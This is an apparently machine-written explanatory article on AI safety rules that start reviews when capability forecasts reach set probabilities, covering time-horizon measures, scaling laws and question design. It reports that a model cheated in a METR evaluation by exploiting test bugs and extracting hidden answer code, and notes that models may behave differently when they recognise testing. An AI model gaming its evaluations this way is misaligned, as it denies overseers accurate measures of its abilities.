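# Rules that tie AI safety reviews to capability forecasts

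## What it means to tie a safety review to a forecast

A forecast trigger is a rule, agreed in advance, that starts a specified action when a forecast reaches a specified level. In AI governance, the action is typically a safety review, which determines whether a developer may continue training a model, use it internally or release it, and on what conditions. The forecast concerns a dangerous ability that developers have not yet found in any model, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. Few complete rules of this kind exist. AI companies publish policies on severe risks, called safety frameworks, but most of the actions in them start only after a test result.

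### The if-then commitment

Rules that wait for a test result usually take the form of an if-then commitment. Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, explained it in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment: "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place". The developer also promises to delay release, or development itself, if the mitigations are not ready.

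In Karnofsky's main example, the "if" is a model that could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. Karnofsky suggests that the person might have a college education, $50,000 and six months but no deep expertise, and that a substantial chance might mean more than 10%. The "then" is that the developer may offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice. The developer must also keep the model's weights (the learned numbers needed to run a copy) where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot do this should neither deploy nor store the model.

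Much of the commitment's appeal is that it contains no date. People who expect such a model next year can sign the same text as people who never expect one, because the sceptics think they are agreeing to little more than some testing. If-then commitments have spread quickly. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls them a key part of companies' safety frameworks and counts 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares 12 frameworks and finds that nine include capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model needs new safeguards.

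Developers learn whether the "if" has come true by running capability evaluations, which test what a model can do. In the weapons example, the ideal test would give novices the model and a laboratory and see whether they succeed. Nobody can run that test safely, so testers use laboratory work with harmless substitutes or, far more often, questions about chemistry and biology. Those questions are easier than the dangerous task, so a poor score is fair evidence that a model lacks the ability, but a good score is only weak evidence that it has it. Even a poor score depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to get the best performance from a model. A model that fails with one prompt may succeed with a better prompt, further training or more tools. Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave differently.

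### Why a test result can come too late

A developer that waits for a test to find a dangerous ability starts work on safeguards when it most needs them finished. In 2024 Karnofsky described reliable refusal of harmful requests as an open research problem, with no guarantee of a solution by any particular date. He also quotes Anthropic's statement that its security and testing teams had to hire heavily to have a reasonable chance of meeting the company's next safety standard in time. In the Carnegie Endowment paper, he advises companies to use their internal predictions of when a dangerous ability will arrive to decide how to staff this work. Companies don't have to act on forecasts used this way, but a forecast trigger would require them to.

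Anthropic's 2023 policy also called for evaluations at every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is roughly the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. Because a model could overshoot between tests, the company aimed to set its warning threshold a factor of six below the level it considered dangerous. A model that fell just short of the threshold at one test and grew fourfold before the next would still be a factor of 1.5 below the dangerous level. This calculation holds only if the ability grows with compute about as the designers assumed, and that assumption is a forecast they made once and built into the rule.

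Some risks arise before a model is released. A thief can steal the weights of an unreleased model, and a company can use one to do AI research. OpenAI's framework therefore requires safeguards during development for models at its "Critical" level, whether or not the company plans to release them.

A measurement can arrive after a company has already crossed the threshold in question, and this may have happened at Anthropic in 2026. METR's evaluators worked inside the company from 12 August to 29 October, with data on unreleased models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in the blogger thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, read her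 colleagues' report as a sign that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold of "dramatic acceleration". Outsiders can hardly check her reading, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. A trigger based on their forecasts might not have set off a review either.

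Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who act too soon may entrench measures that do not work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. A safety review is a fairly modest early step, because it commits the developer to examine the problem before anyone chooses a remedy. It still takes staff time and can delay a model that turns out to be harmless.

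### The six parts of a forecast trigger

Under one hypothetical rule, a review starts if the probability that a model completes 40-hour tasks within 90 days reaches 10%. The 40 hours are the time a skilled person would need for the task, and the 90 days are the period in which a model might first complete it. This rule doesn't specify how to make or update the forecast, or who must act. The table adds those details, which are also hypothetical.

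| Part | What it settles | In the invented rule |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The level of ability that matters | Success on half of the tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours |
| Forecast question | The event, the deadline and the test that decides whether it happened | Will any of the company's models, released or not, reach that level on a named set of tasks within 90 days? |
| Forecasting method | How forecasters arrive at a probability | Five forecasters extend the past trend, adjust for what they know, and report the median |
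| Trigger level | The probability at which action begins | 10% |
| Update rule | When forecasters revise, and on what evidence | Monthly, and within a week of any new model's test results |
| Action and owner | What happens, and who must make it happen | The head of safety opens a review within five working days |

Suppose the forecasters put the probability at 4% in March, 7% in April and 12% in May. The head of safety opens the review in May, although no model has reached the threshold and perhaps none will by August. Without the update rule, the company could keep using the April figure for a year while better models arrived, and still be in compliance. If there were no agreed forecasting method, a manager who disliked the forecast could ask for another one.

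*Silent Revision* (2026), which measures undisclosed changes to ordinary safety frameworks, sorts companies' commitments into nine categories. These include the trigger and its threshold, the method of evaluation, and the action a given result requires of the company. No category covers a forecast question or a trigger probability, presumably because companies write so few of them.

### The numbers in the rule

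The invented rule contains two percentages that are easy to confuse. The 50% in the threshold is a success rate, so a model that meets it fails half the tasks. The 10% is the probability forecasters assign to such a model appearing in the next 90 days.

The threshold itself uses a measure called the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in the working time of a human expert, at which an AI agent should succeed with a given reliability, most often 50%. A 40-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the work; the model may run for much less than 40 hours. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the estimate. Testers run each model about eight times on every task, people do the same tasks against the clock, and analysts fit a curve for the probability of success against the logarithm of human time t:

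p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·log t))

Here a and b are constants for each model, and the 50% horizon is the point where log t = a/b.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the horizon on METR's original chart doubled about every four months. At that pace, a model that reaches 40 hours in 90 days has a horizon of about 24 hours today. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a re-analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that doubling times moved by less than 10% under every variation tried. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the spread between people, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. A true 40-hour horizon could then be measured as 17 hours or as 92. At four months per doubling, that error equals nearly five months of progress, which is longer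 than the rule's 90-day window.

The choice of tasks matters at least as much. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents succeeded at 46% of the company's own research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and at 35% of those that take four to eight. On that set, the 50% horizon is a few hours at most. Long tasks are also harder to use in tests, because people have to do them first. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are getting harder to measure too. The horizon scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Raising a model's horizon from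 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

The forecasters who produce the 10% figure also need to be checked for calibration. Forecasters are well calibrated if events to which they give a 10% chance happen about one time in ten. If the hypothetical rule opens reviews when well-calibrated forecasters give 10%, about nine reviews in ten will be followed by a 90-day period in which no model crosses the threshold. These false alarms are expected with such a low trigger level and are not evidence against the forecasters.

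A common measure of overall accuracy is the Brier score, the mean squared gap between the forecast probabilities p and the outcomes o, where o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p − o)²

A lower Brier score is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. If a crossing occurs in one of ten separate 90-day periods, a forecaster who gave 10% every time scores 0.09, and one who gave 0% every time scores 0.10. The scores are almost the same, but only the first forecaster would ever have started a review. For rare and serious events, a good Brier score is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster would have given warning.

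### Measurements, proxies and forecasts

A forecast trigger can require a safety review before anyone has trained the model in question. People often confuse this with a rule that responds to a measured capability, especially when the developer leaves a safety margin. Google DeepMind, for example, designs "early warning evaluations" to give it a buffer before a model reaches a dangerous level. These are not forecast triggers, because they depend on how an existing model performs in a test.

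A proxy trigger is based on something that stands in for capability and is easier to measure, such as training compute or the months since the last evaluation. Anthropic's fourfold steps were of this kind, and OpenAI's 2023 framework called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Proxies leave little room for argument, which is useful in a rule that a company might want to escape. But they don't adjust to new evidence. A fourfold step triggers the same test however alarming the last results were, whereas forecasters can take those results into account the next day.

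Most existing rules use a measured capability or a proxy as the trigger. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) describes the triggers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as internal capability levels at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Even specialists in forecasting have recommended observable signs over probabilities. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) advises decision-makers to reassess their assumptions when, for instance, AI systems can complete multiweek software projects on their own. It also warns that a 20% chance of some event is little help to an official in judging whether a given action would change the odds. A forecast trigger only partly addresses this problem, because it settles in advance what the official will do at 20% but doesn't show that the action would help.

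*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) gives the more basic reason for leaving forecasts out. If-then commitments act as "tripwires rather than forecasts", so nobody has to predict when a capability will arrive. Mengesha and colleagues think this is a strength, because experts' AI timelines differ by orders of magnitude and abilities can emerge abruptly. A forecast trigger loses some of that neutrality, since people who disagree about timelines must agree on a method and a probability. This matters less if the question is much narrower than the ones experts disagree about, with a named test and a 90-day deadline. It also matters less because tripwires rest on predictions too, as Anthropic's buffer did, though the people subject to them rarely see those predictions written down or revised.

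Company policies have made limited use of forecasts. OpenAI's 2023 framework promised tighter security if the company's models reach "(or are forecasted to reach)" its "high" level of risk. The clause sets a threshold and an action, but it doesn't specify how likely a model must be to reach the threshold, or what period the forecast must cover.

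## Defining the threshold and the forecast question

A forecast trigger needs a question that people would have to answer the same way on a given date. Without one, two people who agree that AI might help someone start a pandemic could still disagree, years later, about whether it has come close to doing so. Most of the work of writing the question goes into the resolution criteria, the written test for whether the event has happened.

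### From a worry to a question

In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (2026), the economist Jason Abaluck proposes that regulators act on forecasts of dangerous events instead of waiting for tests to find dangerous abilities. He wants each forecast question to be as precise as a contract on Polymarket or Kalshi, markets where people bet on future events. His template has five components, which he fills in for a biological disaster involving GPT-7, a hypothetical OpenAI model. The table shows his example beside a question about hacking ability.

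| Component | Abaluck's biological question | A cyber question in the same form |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning event | OpenAI gives the public general access to GPT-7 before 1 June 2028, without enhanced biosecurity safeguards | None |
| Outcome and severity | An AI-assisted biological incident kills at least 1 million people | A model solves, half the time, hacking challenges that take a median expert eight hours |
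| Date | By 1 June 2029 | Within 90 days |
| Scope | Deaths anywhere in the world | Any of the company's models, released or not |
| Causal role of the model | The incident would not have happened without GPT-7, or GPT-7 contributed substantially | None |

The cyber outcome comes from METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample policy for an imaginary developer. The 90 days and the scope are illustrative.

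Even Abaluck's careful wording leaves some gaps. He gives three examples of the missing safeguards: training the model to refuse dangerous biology requests, checking the identity of customers who make them, and restricting access by tier. He doesn't specify what happens if OpenAI adopts only one. The length of the risk period also depends on the release date. A release in January 2027 would leave almost two and a half years for the disaster to occur, while a release in May 2028 would leave only one year. Forecasters therefore have to predict OpenAI's schedule as well as the danger. Counting twelve months from the release would fix this.

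The severity level is clear but strict. The question would resolve as "no" if an attack killed 900,000 people, or if the police stopped an attack the day before it was due to happen. The causal component excludes disasters in which the attackers merely happened to have a GPT-7 account. But investigators would have to establish the model's role from chat logs and other evidence the attackers left behind, which might well take longer than the deadline allows.

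The main advantage of asking about capability, for a rule meant to give warning, is that the question can be answered within days of a test, whereas a question about harm can be answered "yes" only after the harm has happened. METR's example framework is concerned with a model that could carry out damaging cyberattacks on its own, at no greater cost than hiring human experts. The measure it uses, shown in the table, is 50% reliability on eight-hour challenges. This measure leaves out cost, so a model that used a million dollars of computing on each challenge would meet it even though hiring experts would be cheaper.

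The question's author still has to choose the challenges, the number of attempts, the tools, and the people whose working time defines a "median expert". These choices can decide the result. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test in which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of a set of software flaws. Other researchers then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that supplies a model with tools and organises its work, and it exploited 71% of the flaws on a single attempt and all of them with several attempts. Because results can improve this much without any change to the model, a good question specifies whether a company crosses the threshold when it trains the model or when someone finds the better method.

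Some dangerous abilities have no agreed numerical threshold. For chemical and biological weapons, METR's framework compares new models with Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, three models whose developers had treated them as possibly dangerous. METR presumes that a model with similar scores on biology benchmarks belongs in the same tier, unless later evidence, such as a laboratory study with novices, suggests otherwise. Forecasters can look up the scores, but they also have to predict whether anyone will publish a study that changes what the scores mean. METR is concerned with weapons that kill more than 100 people, a much lower toll than the 1 million in Abaluck's question.

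*Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, helps explain why these questions look so different. It separates "enabling capability thresholds", at which a model could make extreme harm possible, from "acceptable training or deployment thresholds", which determine whether a company may train or deploy a model once it has added safeguards. METR's cyber tier is an enabling capability threshold. Abaluck's forecast is relevant to the decision about deployment because it estimates the harm from a particular kind of release.

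Abaluck rightly objects that capability thresholds may be poor proxies for danger, or that developers may reach them only after a dangerous change in some ability nobody measures. But a forecast trigger only has to open a safety review, and reviewers can then work out how much harm a release would do. A narrow capability question is usually better for that purpose because people can check the answer.

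### Precursors that give no warning

When testers can't safely measure the dangerous ability, or want earlier warning of it, they can write the question about a precursor capability, an easier ability that they expect to appear first. For instance, a model will probably manage basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) set out the assumptions behind this approach in *Declare and Justify* and argue that nobody can yet justify them rigorously.

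One assumption behind a precursor test is that the dangerous ability requires the precursor. If a model can reach the same result in a way the testers didn't think of, it may become dangerous while still failing the test. Barnett and Thiergart think this is especially hard to rule out for AI systems acting on their own, which may not solve problems the way people do.

The two abilities may also appear together, because a new training method or better scaffolding could improve both at once. The precursor would then still be a sign of danger, but it would appear too late to serve as a warning.

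Even when the precursor does come first, the gap may be too short. If g is the time between the two abilities, τ the time between tests, and s the time needed to prepare safeguards, a developer can be sure of being ready only if

g ≥ τ + s

In the worst case, a precursor appears just after a test and goes unnoticed until the next one. If tests run every three months and safeguards take four months to prepare, the precursor must appear at least seven months before the dangerous ability. If the gap is five months, the developer may have only two months to prepare the safeguards. If it is two months, the dangerous ability may arrive before any test has found the precursor.

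Forecasters can help with a short gap because they can revise their forecasts between tests. They can help much less if the dangerous ability can emerge without the precursor, since they would be watching the wrong thing.

One recent cyber test suggests how short the gap can be. The UK's AI Security Institute spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on every attempt, while the later GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished. A rule that opened a review at a 25% success rate would have given no warning between those two models. A measure of partial progress through the network might have given some, which is a reason to prefer graded tests for precursors over pass-fail tests.

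### Measures that run out or prove faulty

A forecast question can be clear when it is written and still have no clear answer when it has to be resolved. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how this can happen with the time horizon, the measure used for the 40-hour threshold in the invented rule. METR (2026) evaluated Sol in June 2026 and found that it cheated more often than any other public model tested in the same setup. Sol exploited bugs in the tests or used methods that the tasks forbade, and in one case it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its measured time horizon depended on how the testers treated those attempts.

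| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Past 40 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | Yes |

There is a case for each treatment. A model that cheats hasn't done the task, but it may be able to do it without cheating. A model that breaks out of its test environment has shown a different, worrying skill. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, although it may seem the neutral choice. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

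The confidence intervals also make it unclear whether the threshold has been met. Under the usual method, the best estimate is far below 40 hours, but the upper limit is exactly 40. A company would start its review if it took the more cautious approach of acting on the upper limit, but not if it acted on the best estimate. Resolution criteria should therefore specify how testers score cheating and which of these figures counts.

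METR concluded that Sol did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It looked at benchmark results that OpenAI had shared and at the long-term trend in AI capabilities, and judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. This was a reasonable decision for an evaluator with poor data, but it would be an awkward way to resolve a forecast, because forecasters who had extended the trend would be scored by an assessor who had relied on the same trend.

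A 40-hour threshold would have been difficult to test even without the cheating. The suite had more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Any estimate of 40 hours therefore extends the fitted curve beyond the longest task. METR's November update added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, as Newsroom America reported, but the open-ended tasks need human judges. One asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Other judges might have rated them higher. A forecast question that relies on such tasks has to specify the judges and a marking scheme, or people who disagree about the model will end up arguing over the marks.

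Cyber tests have the same problem at the top of the scale. Engadget reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy in all 12 of its attempts. The success rate on that test can no longer distinguish this model from a better one, so a company that had planned to use it for a higher threshold would need another test.

Other measures are unreliable because they contain mistakes. Developers widely used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, to compare their models. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59% of those had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, so a model that solved every problem correctly could still have scored as low as 84% and stayed below a rule's 90% threshold. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which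 would raise scores, so the net effect of the two faults is unpredictable.

The people writing the question can't foresee every such fault, but they can name a substitute test and the person who decides when to use it. If they wait until someone finds a fault, whoever chooses the substitute will already know which test would start a review.

### Waiting for a company to announce it

Some question writers avoid the trouble with tests by asking when the developer itself will report reaching a threshold. In mid-2025 the forecasting site Metaculus opened two such questions about the risk levels in Anthropic's safety framework. Metaculus' *When will Anthropic first report that an AI system reached or surpassed* (2025) asked about level 4 for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and the estimate was 16 October 2027. Metaculus' *When will Anthropic first report that an AI system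 has reached* (2025) asked about AI research and development, and the estimates were August 2027 for level 4 and February 2028 for level 5. Only three people had answered one question and two the other, so the wording of the questions is more instructive than the dates, which carry little weight as forecasts.

Both questions had more than a decade to run and depended on levels that Anthropic could redefine at any time. In February 2026, the company overhauled the policy and dropped its central commitment (Fortune, 2026). Its newer documents use labels such as "CB-2" for chemical and biological risks and "Cyber Tier 2". Anyone resolving the two questions now has to decide whether a new label means the same as "level 4".

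The forecasting firm FutureSearch dealt with the change by writing a broader question, *Will Anthropic make a formal public ASL-4-equivalent capability-threshold determination*. "ASL" refers to the AI Safety Levels in Anthropic's earlier policy. The question resolves as "yes" if, before 21 May 2027, Anthropic formally states that a model has crossed any of several next-tier thresholds, or if it activates equivalent safeguards. In November 2026, FutureSearch put the probability at 78%. It considered new safeguards the most likely route to "yes", but warned that Anthropic's managers might describe them as policy updates, in which case the question could resolve as "no" even if the company's models had crossed the threshold.

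Anthropic's announcement of 10 November was hard to classify. The company told investors that it had met its threshold for AI research, which concerns AI-assisted work doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, in which Anthropic based its decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". But the system card (a published account of a model's tests and risks) for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, gave Anthropic's judgment that this model had not met the threshold, though the company called that assessment uncertain.

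As Zinner notes, both statements can be true, because one is about the company's progress and the other is about a single model. A question about when "Anthropic" reaches the threshold would resolve as "yes" on 10 November. FutureSearch decided that the filing didn't count because its question requires a statement about a model. Using the filing to score forecasters would also be somewhat circular, since Anthropic itself relied on a forecast.

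OpenAI's announcements name models, but a model's release may come well after the capability first appears. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi reports that OpenAI called GPT-6.2 Astra its first externally released model to meet its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. An internal model could have met that threshold months earlier.

Companies sometimes also take precautions without deciding whether they have crossed a threshold. The investor site Webull reports that Anthropic is acting as though its models can significantly help people make chemical or biological weapons. A forecast question about what Anthropic "reports" could resolve either way on that statement unless its author specifies in advance how precautionary decisions count.

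Question writers can make these questions resolve more reliably by quoting a threshold's full text instead of its label, and by naming an outside evaluator whose finding counts if the company makes no announcement. But outside evaluators often depend on the company too. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its post. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information.

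### Forecasts that never get a score

Abaluck's biological question is conditional, so forecasts are scored only if OpenAI releases GPT-7 without enhanced safeguards. If forecasters give a high probability and a review then stops the release, nobody learns whether they were right. Only forecasts low enough to let the release go ahead are scored. Forecasters who exaggerate the danger whenever they are unsure could therefore keep an excellent record, because their worst forecasts would never be scored.

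The hypothetical 40-hour question has no condition, so it can always be scored, but a review can still distort the result. If reviewers pause training, no model crosses the threshold within 90 days, and a correct warning looks like a false alarm. If they delay only the release, testers can still measure the unreleased model and score the forecast fairly. Question writers should therefore prefer an event that the review is unlikely to prevent.

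A conditional probability also doesn't show what the review would change. Suppose forecasters estimate a 2% chance of disaster if OpenAI releases GPT-7 without safeguards. Adding safeguards might lower the chance only to 1.9% if attackers could easily switch to a rival's model, but to 0.1% if they couldn't. The forecast is 2% in both cases, even though the safeguards reduce the risk far more in the second.

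A company's decision to release a model is also evidence about how dangerous the model is. OpenAI might release GPT-7 without safeguards only if its own tests had found nothing alarming, and forecasters would take that into account. In statistical notation, P(disaster | release) is the chance of disaster given that the company chooses to release the model, and P(disaster | do(release)) is the chance if someone forced the company to release it regardless of its test results. A regulator deciding whether to leave the choice to the company needs to know the difference between these two probabilities, and a forecast of the first alone doesn't provide it.

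Abaluck accepts that forecasts of what different policies would change are more relevant in principle, but he prefers conditional forecasts because a policy's effect depends heavily on its details. He thinks conditional forecasts are better at indicating that some action is necessary than at identifying the right one. That makes them a reasonably good basis for a safety review, which can compare remedies, but a weaker basis for the pause on development that Abaluck suggests as the most natural response.

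Because scores for disaster forecasts are missing, Abaluck suggests testing forecasters on similar events that happen more often. These include model release dates, benchmark results of unreleased models, security incidents short of a disaster, and how well models persuade people to do things such as buy a product. He also suggests forecasting how much a new model can speed up the training of another. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview made the training of a small neural network about 52 times faster, compared with 4 times for a skilled human, and Abaluck would repeat the exercise with more sophisticated models. If forecasters with inside information can't beat public forecasts on questions like these, regulators have little reason to trust them on disasters.

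The proposal partly answers a worry that Barnett and Thiergart raise in *Declare and Justify*. Evaluators have no track record of forecasting capabilities, and there may be too few generations of models left to build one before the models become dangerous. Forecasting frequent events would give evaluators dozens of results for each generation. If they gave each of 50 events a 10% chance, about five should happen, and ten would be a fairly strong sign that their forecasts were too low. But forecasts of a disaster are likely to be much lower than 10%, and a comparable check of 1% forecasts would take about 500 events.

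Skill at predicting benchmark scores also may not carry over to predicting attacks. Someone who predicts scores well understands how a company's models are improving, but needs different knowledge to judge whether terrorists will try to use a model and whether they will succeed. Capability questions require much less extrapolation, because last month's test results closely resemble the event that forecasters have to predict.

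## Methods for forecasting when a threshold will be crossed

To apply the 40-hour rule, someone has to estimate the probability that the threshold will be crossed. Forecasters can fit curves to the results of past models, or ask experts, traders or other AI systems for a judgment. These methods need different data and go wrong in different ways, so a company writing a forecast trigger should choose a method that suits its particular threshold.

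### From training compute to task performance

Scaling laws relate the resources used to train a model to how well it performs. The best-established laws predict loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, use a law that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

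Here L is the loss, N is the number of weights in the model and D is the amount of training data. E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became. Researchers train many models of different sizes and choose the values of E, A, B, α and β that best fit the results. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so a developer that knows its computing budget can estimate its next model's loss before training begins.

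A loss figure doesn't show whether a model can break into a company's network. Forecasters must also predict task performance from compute or loss, and this second step is much less reliable. According to Pimpale and colleagues, David Owen found in 2024 that compute predicted models' combined performance on a large collection of tasks but not their performance on individual tasks. This is a problem for forecast triggers, which usually concern one kind of task.

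Some abilities also seem to appear suddenly as models grow. Pimpale and colleagues cite work by Schaeffer and others, who showed in 2023 that these jumps depend heavily on how researchers score the task. If a task requires ten correct steps, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time will finish the task about 11% of the time, and one that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish it about 60% of the time. Forecasters who record only finished tasks will therefore see a sudden jump where those who record each step would see a fairly gentle rise.

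Companies no longer disclose how much compute they used to train most leading models, which is a further problem for outside forecasters. Observational scaling laws, which Ruan and colleagues developed in 2024, avoid this problem by using the test scores of existing models. They used principal component analysis, a statistical technique, to find the weighted combination of benchmark scores that best captured the differences between many models. This combination accounted for around 80% of the variation, so it can serve as a rough measure of general capability. Forecasters can fit a curve from this measure to the benchmark they care about, but they can't place a new family of models on the scale until someone has tested it on several benchmarks.

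Pimpale and colleagues wanted to predict how well the best AI agents would perform on a given date. They compared six methods, two of which went directly from training compute or release date to a benchmark score. The other four first predicted general capability, using either Ruan's measure or a model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. The method they chose for their forecasts starts from the release date and has two equations:

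Elo = a × date + b

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(c × Elo + d))

The first equation was fitted to the models that had the highest Elo when they came out, and the second to all the models in the dataset. A backtest compared the six methods by fitting each one to older models and checking its predictions against newer ones. It covered 38 models and six benchmarks. The table gives the typical error for leading models, in percentage points of benchmark score.

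| Intermediate measure | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Ruan's capability measure | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date did better than compute in both two-step comparisons, perhaps because it reflects improvements in algorithms as well as larger training runs. Pimpale and colleagues used Elo despite its slightly larger error because nearly all the leading public models have a rating. An error of 9.5 points is large for a company trying to tell whether its next model will score 85% or 90%. Some test periods were only two months long, so the backtest gives little evidence about forecasts a year ahead.

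The forecasts Pimpale and colleagues made in February 2025 depended heavily on the scaffolding used to run the agents. With the best scaffolding available to the public, they expected agents to reach 90% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified around March 2026. With their own simple scaffolding, they expected this in January 2028. For Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, the two dates were December 2026 and June 2027. A safety rule should normally use the earlier date, since a capable attacker would also look for the best scaffolding.

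They also estimated how uncertain the dates were by bootstrapping. They redrew the data at random, refitted the curves and recorded the new date, repeating this process 10,000 times. The 95% interval for the earlier Cybench date ran from April 2026 to April 2029. For RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research on which they expected agents to match human experts in December 2026, the interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033.

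A forecast trigger could use these simulated dates. If 1,200 of the 10,000 fell within the next 90 days, the forecast probability would be 12%. But bootstrapping measures only the uncertainty from having few data points. It assumes that the curves will continue to hold, and Pimpale and colleagues warn that they may not. Their data came mostly from models that improved through larger initial training runs, whereas newer models, beginning with OpenAI's o1, also improve by using more computing power on each answer.

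### Extending a trend

The simplest method needs only a capability measure that has been doubling at a steady rate. The time left is:

days to threshold = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ current level)

The number of doublings still needed is the base-2 logarithm of the threshold divided by the current time horizon. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a time horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released on 24 November 2025. A 40-hour threshold is 2,400 minutes, or 7.5 times as long, so reaching it would take 2.9 doublings. METR calculated the doubling time for three periods, and each gives a different date for crossing the threshold.

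| Models included | Doubling time | Days from 24 November 2025 | Forecast date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 days | About 260 | August 2026 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | About 380 | December 2026 |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | About 570 | June 2027 |

METR corrected its estimates in March 2026, so these dates illustrate the method and aren't a current forecast. Changing only the period moves the date by ten months. A company that wanted to postpone a review could choose the longest period and truthfully say it had used all the data.

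Choosing well requires some idea of why progress sped up. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, suggests that the faster trend began in 2024 with reasoning models such as o1. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a post on LessWrong, predicts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) makes up a sizeable share of compute spending. Companies can shift money quickly into a new kind of training only while its share is small. Forecasters who accept this argument might start with the 89-day figure and lengthen it for later doublings. Those who think AI is now speeding up AI research might shorten it.

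The starting level is uncertain too. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes. With an 89-day doubling time, the lower figure puts the crossing in late October 2026 and the upper figure puts it in late April, six months earlier.

Even the choice of tasks affects the forecast. With METR's previous set, the estimate for Opus 4.5 was 289 minutes and the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, which gives a crossing in October 2026. Switching to the January set made the date about eleven weeks earlier, although no new model had appeared. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, so the line between them became steeper. METR had also timed people on only five of the 31 tasks estimated to take eight hours or more, and used estimated times for the other 26.

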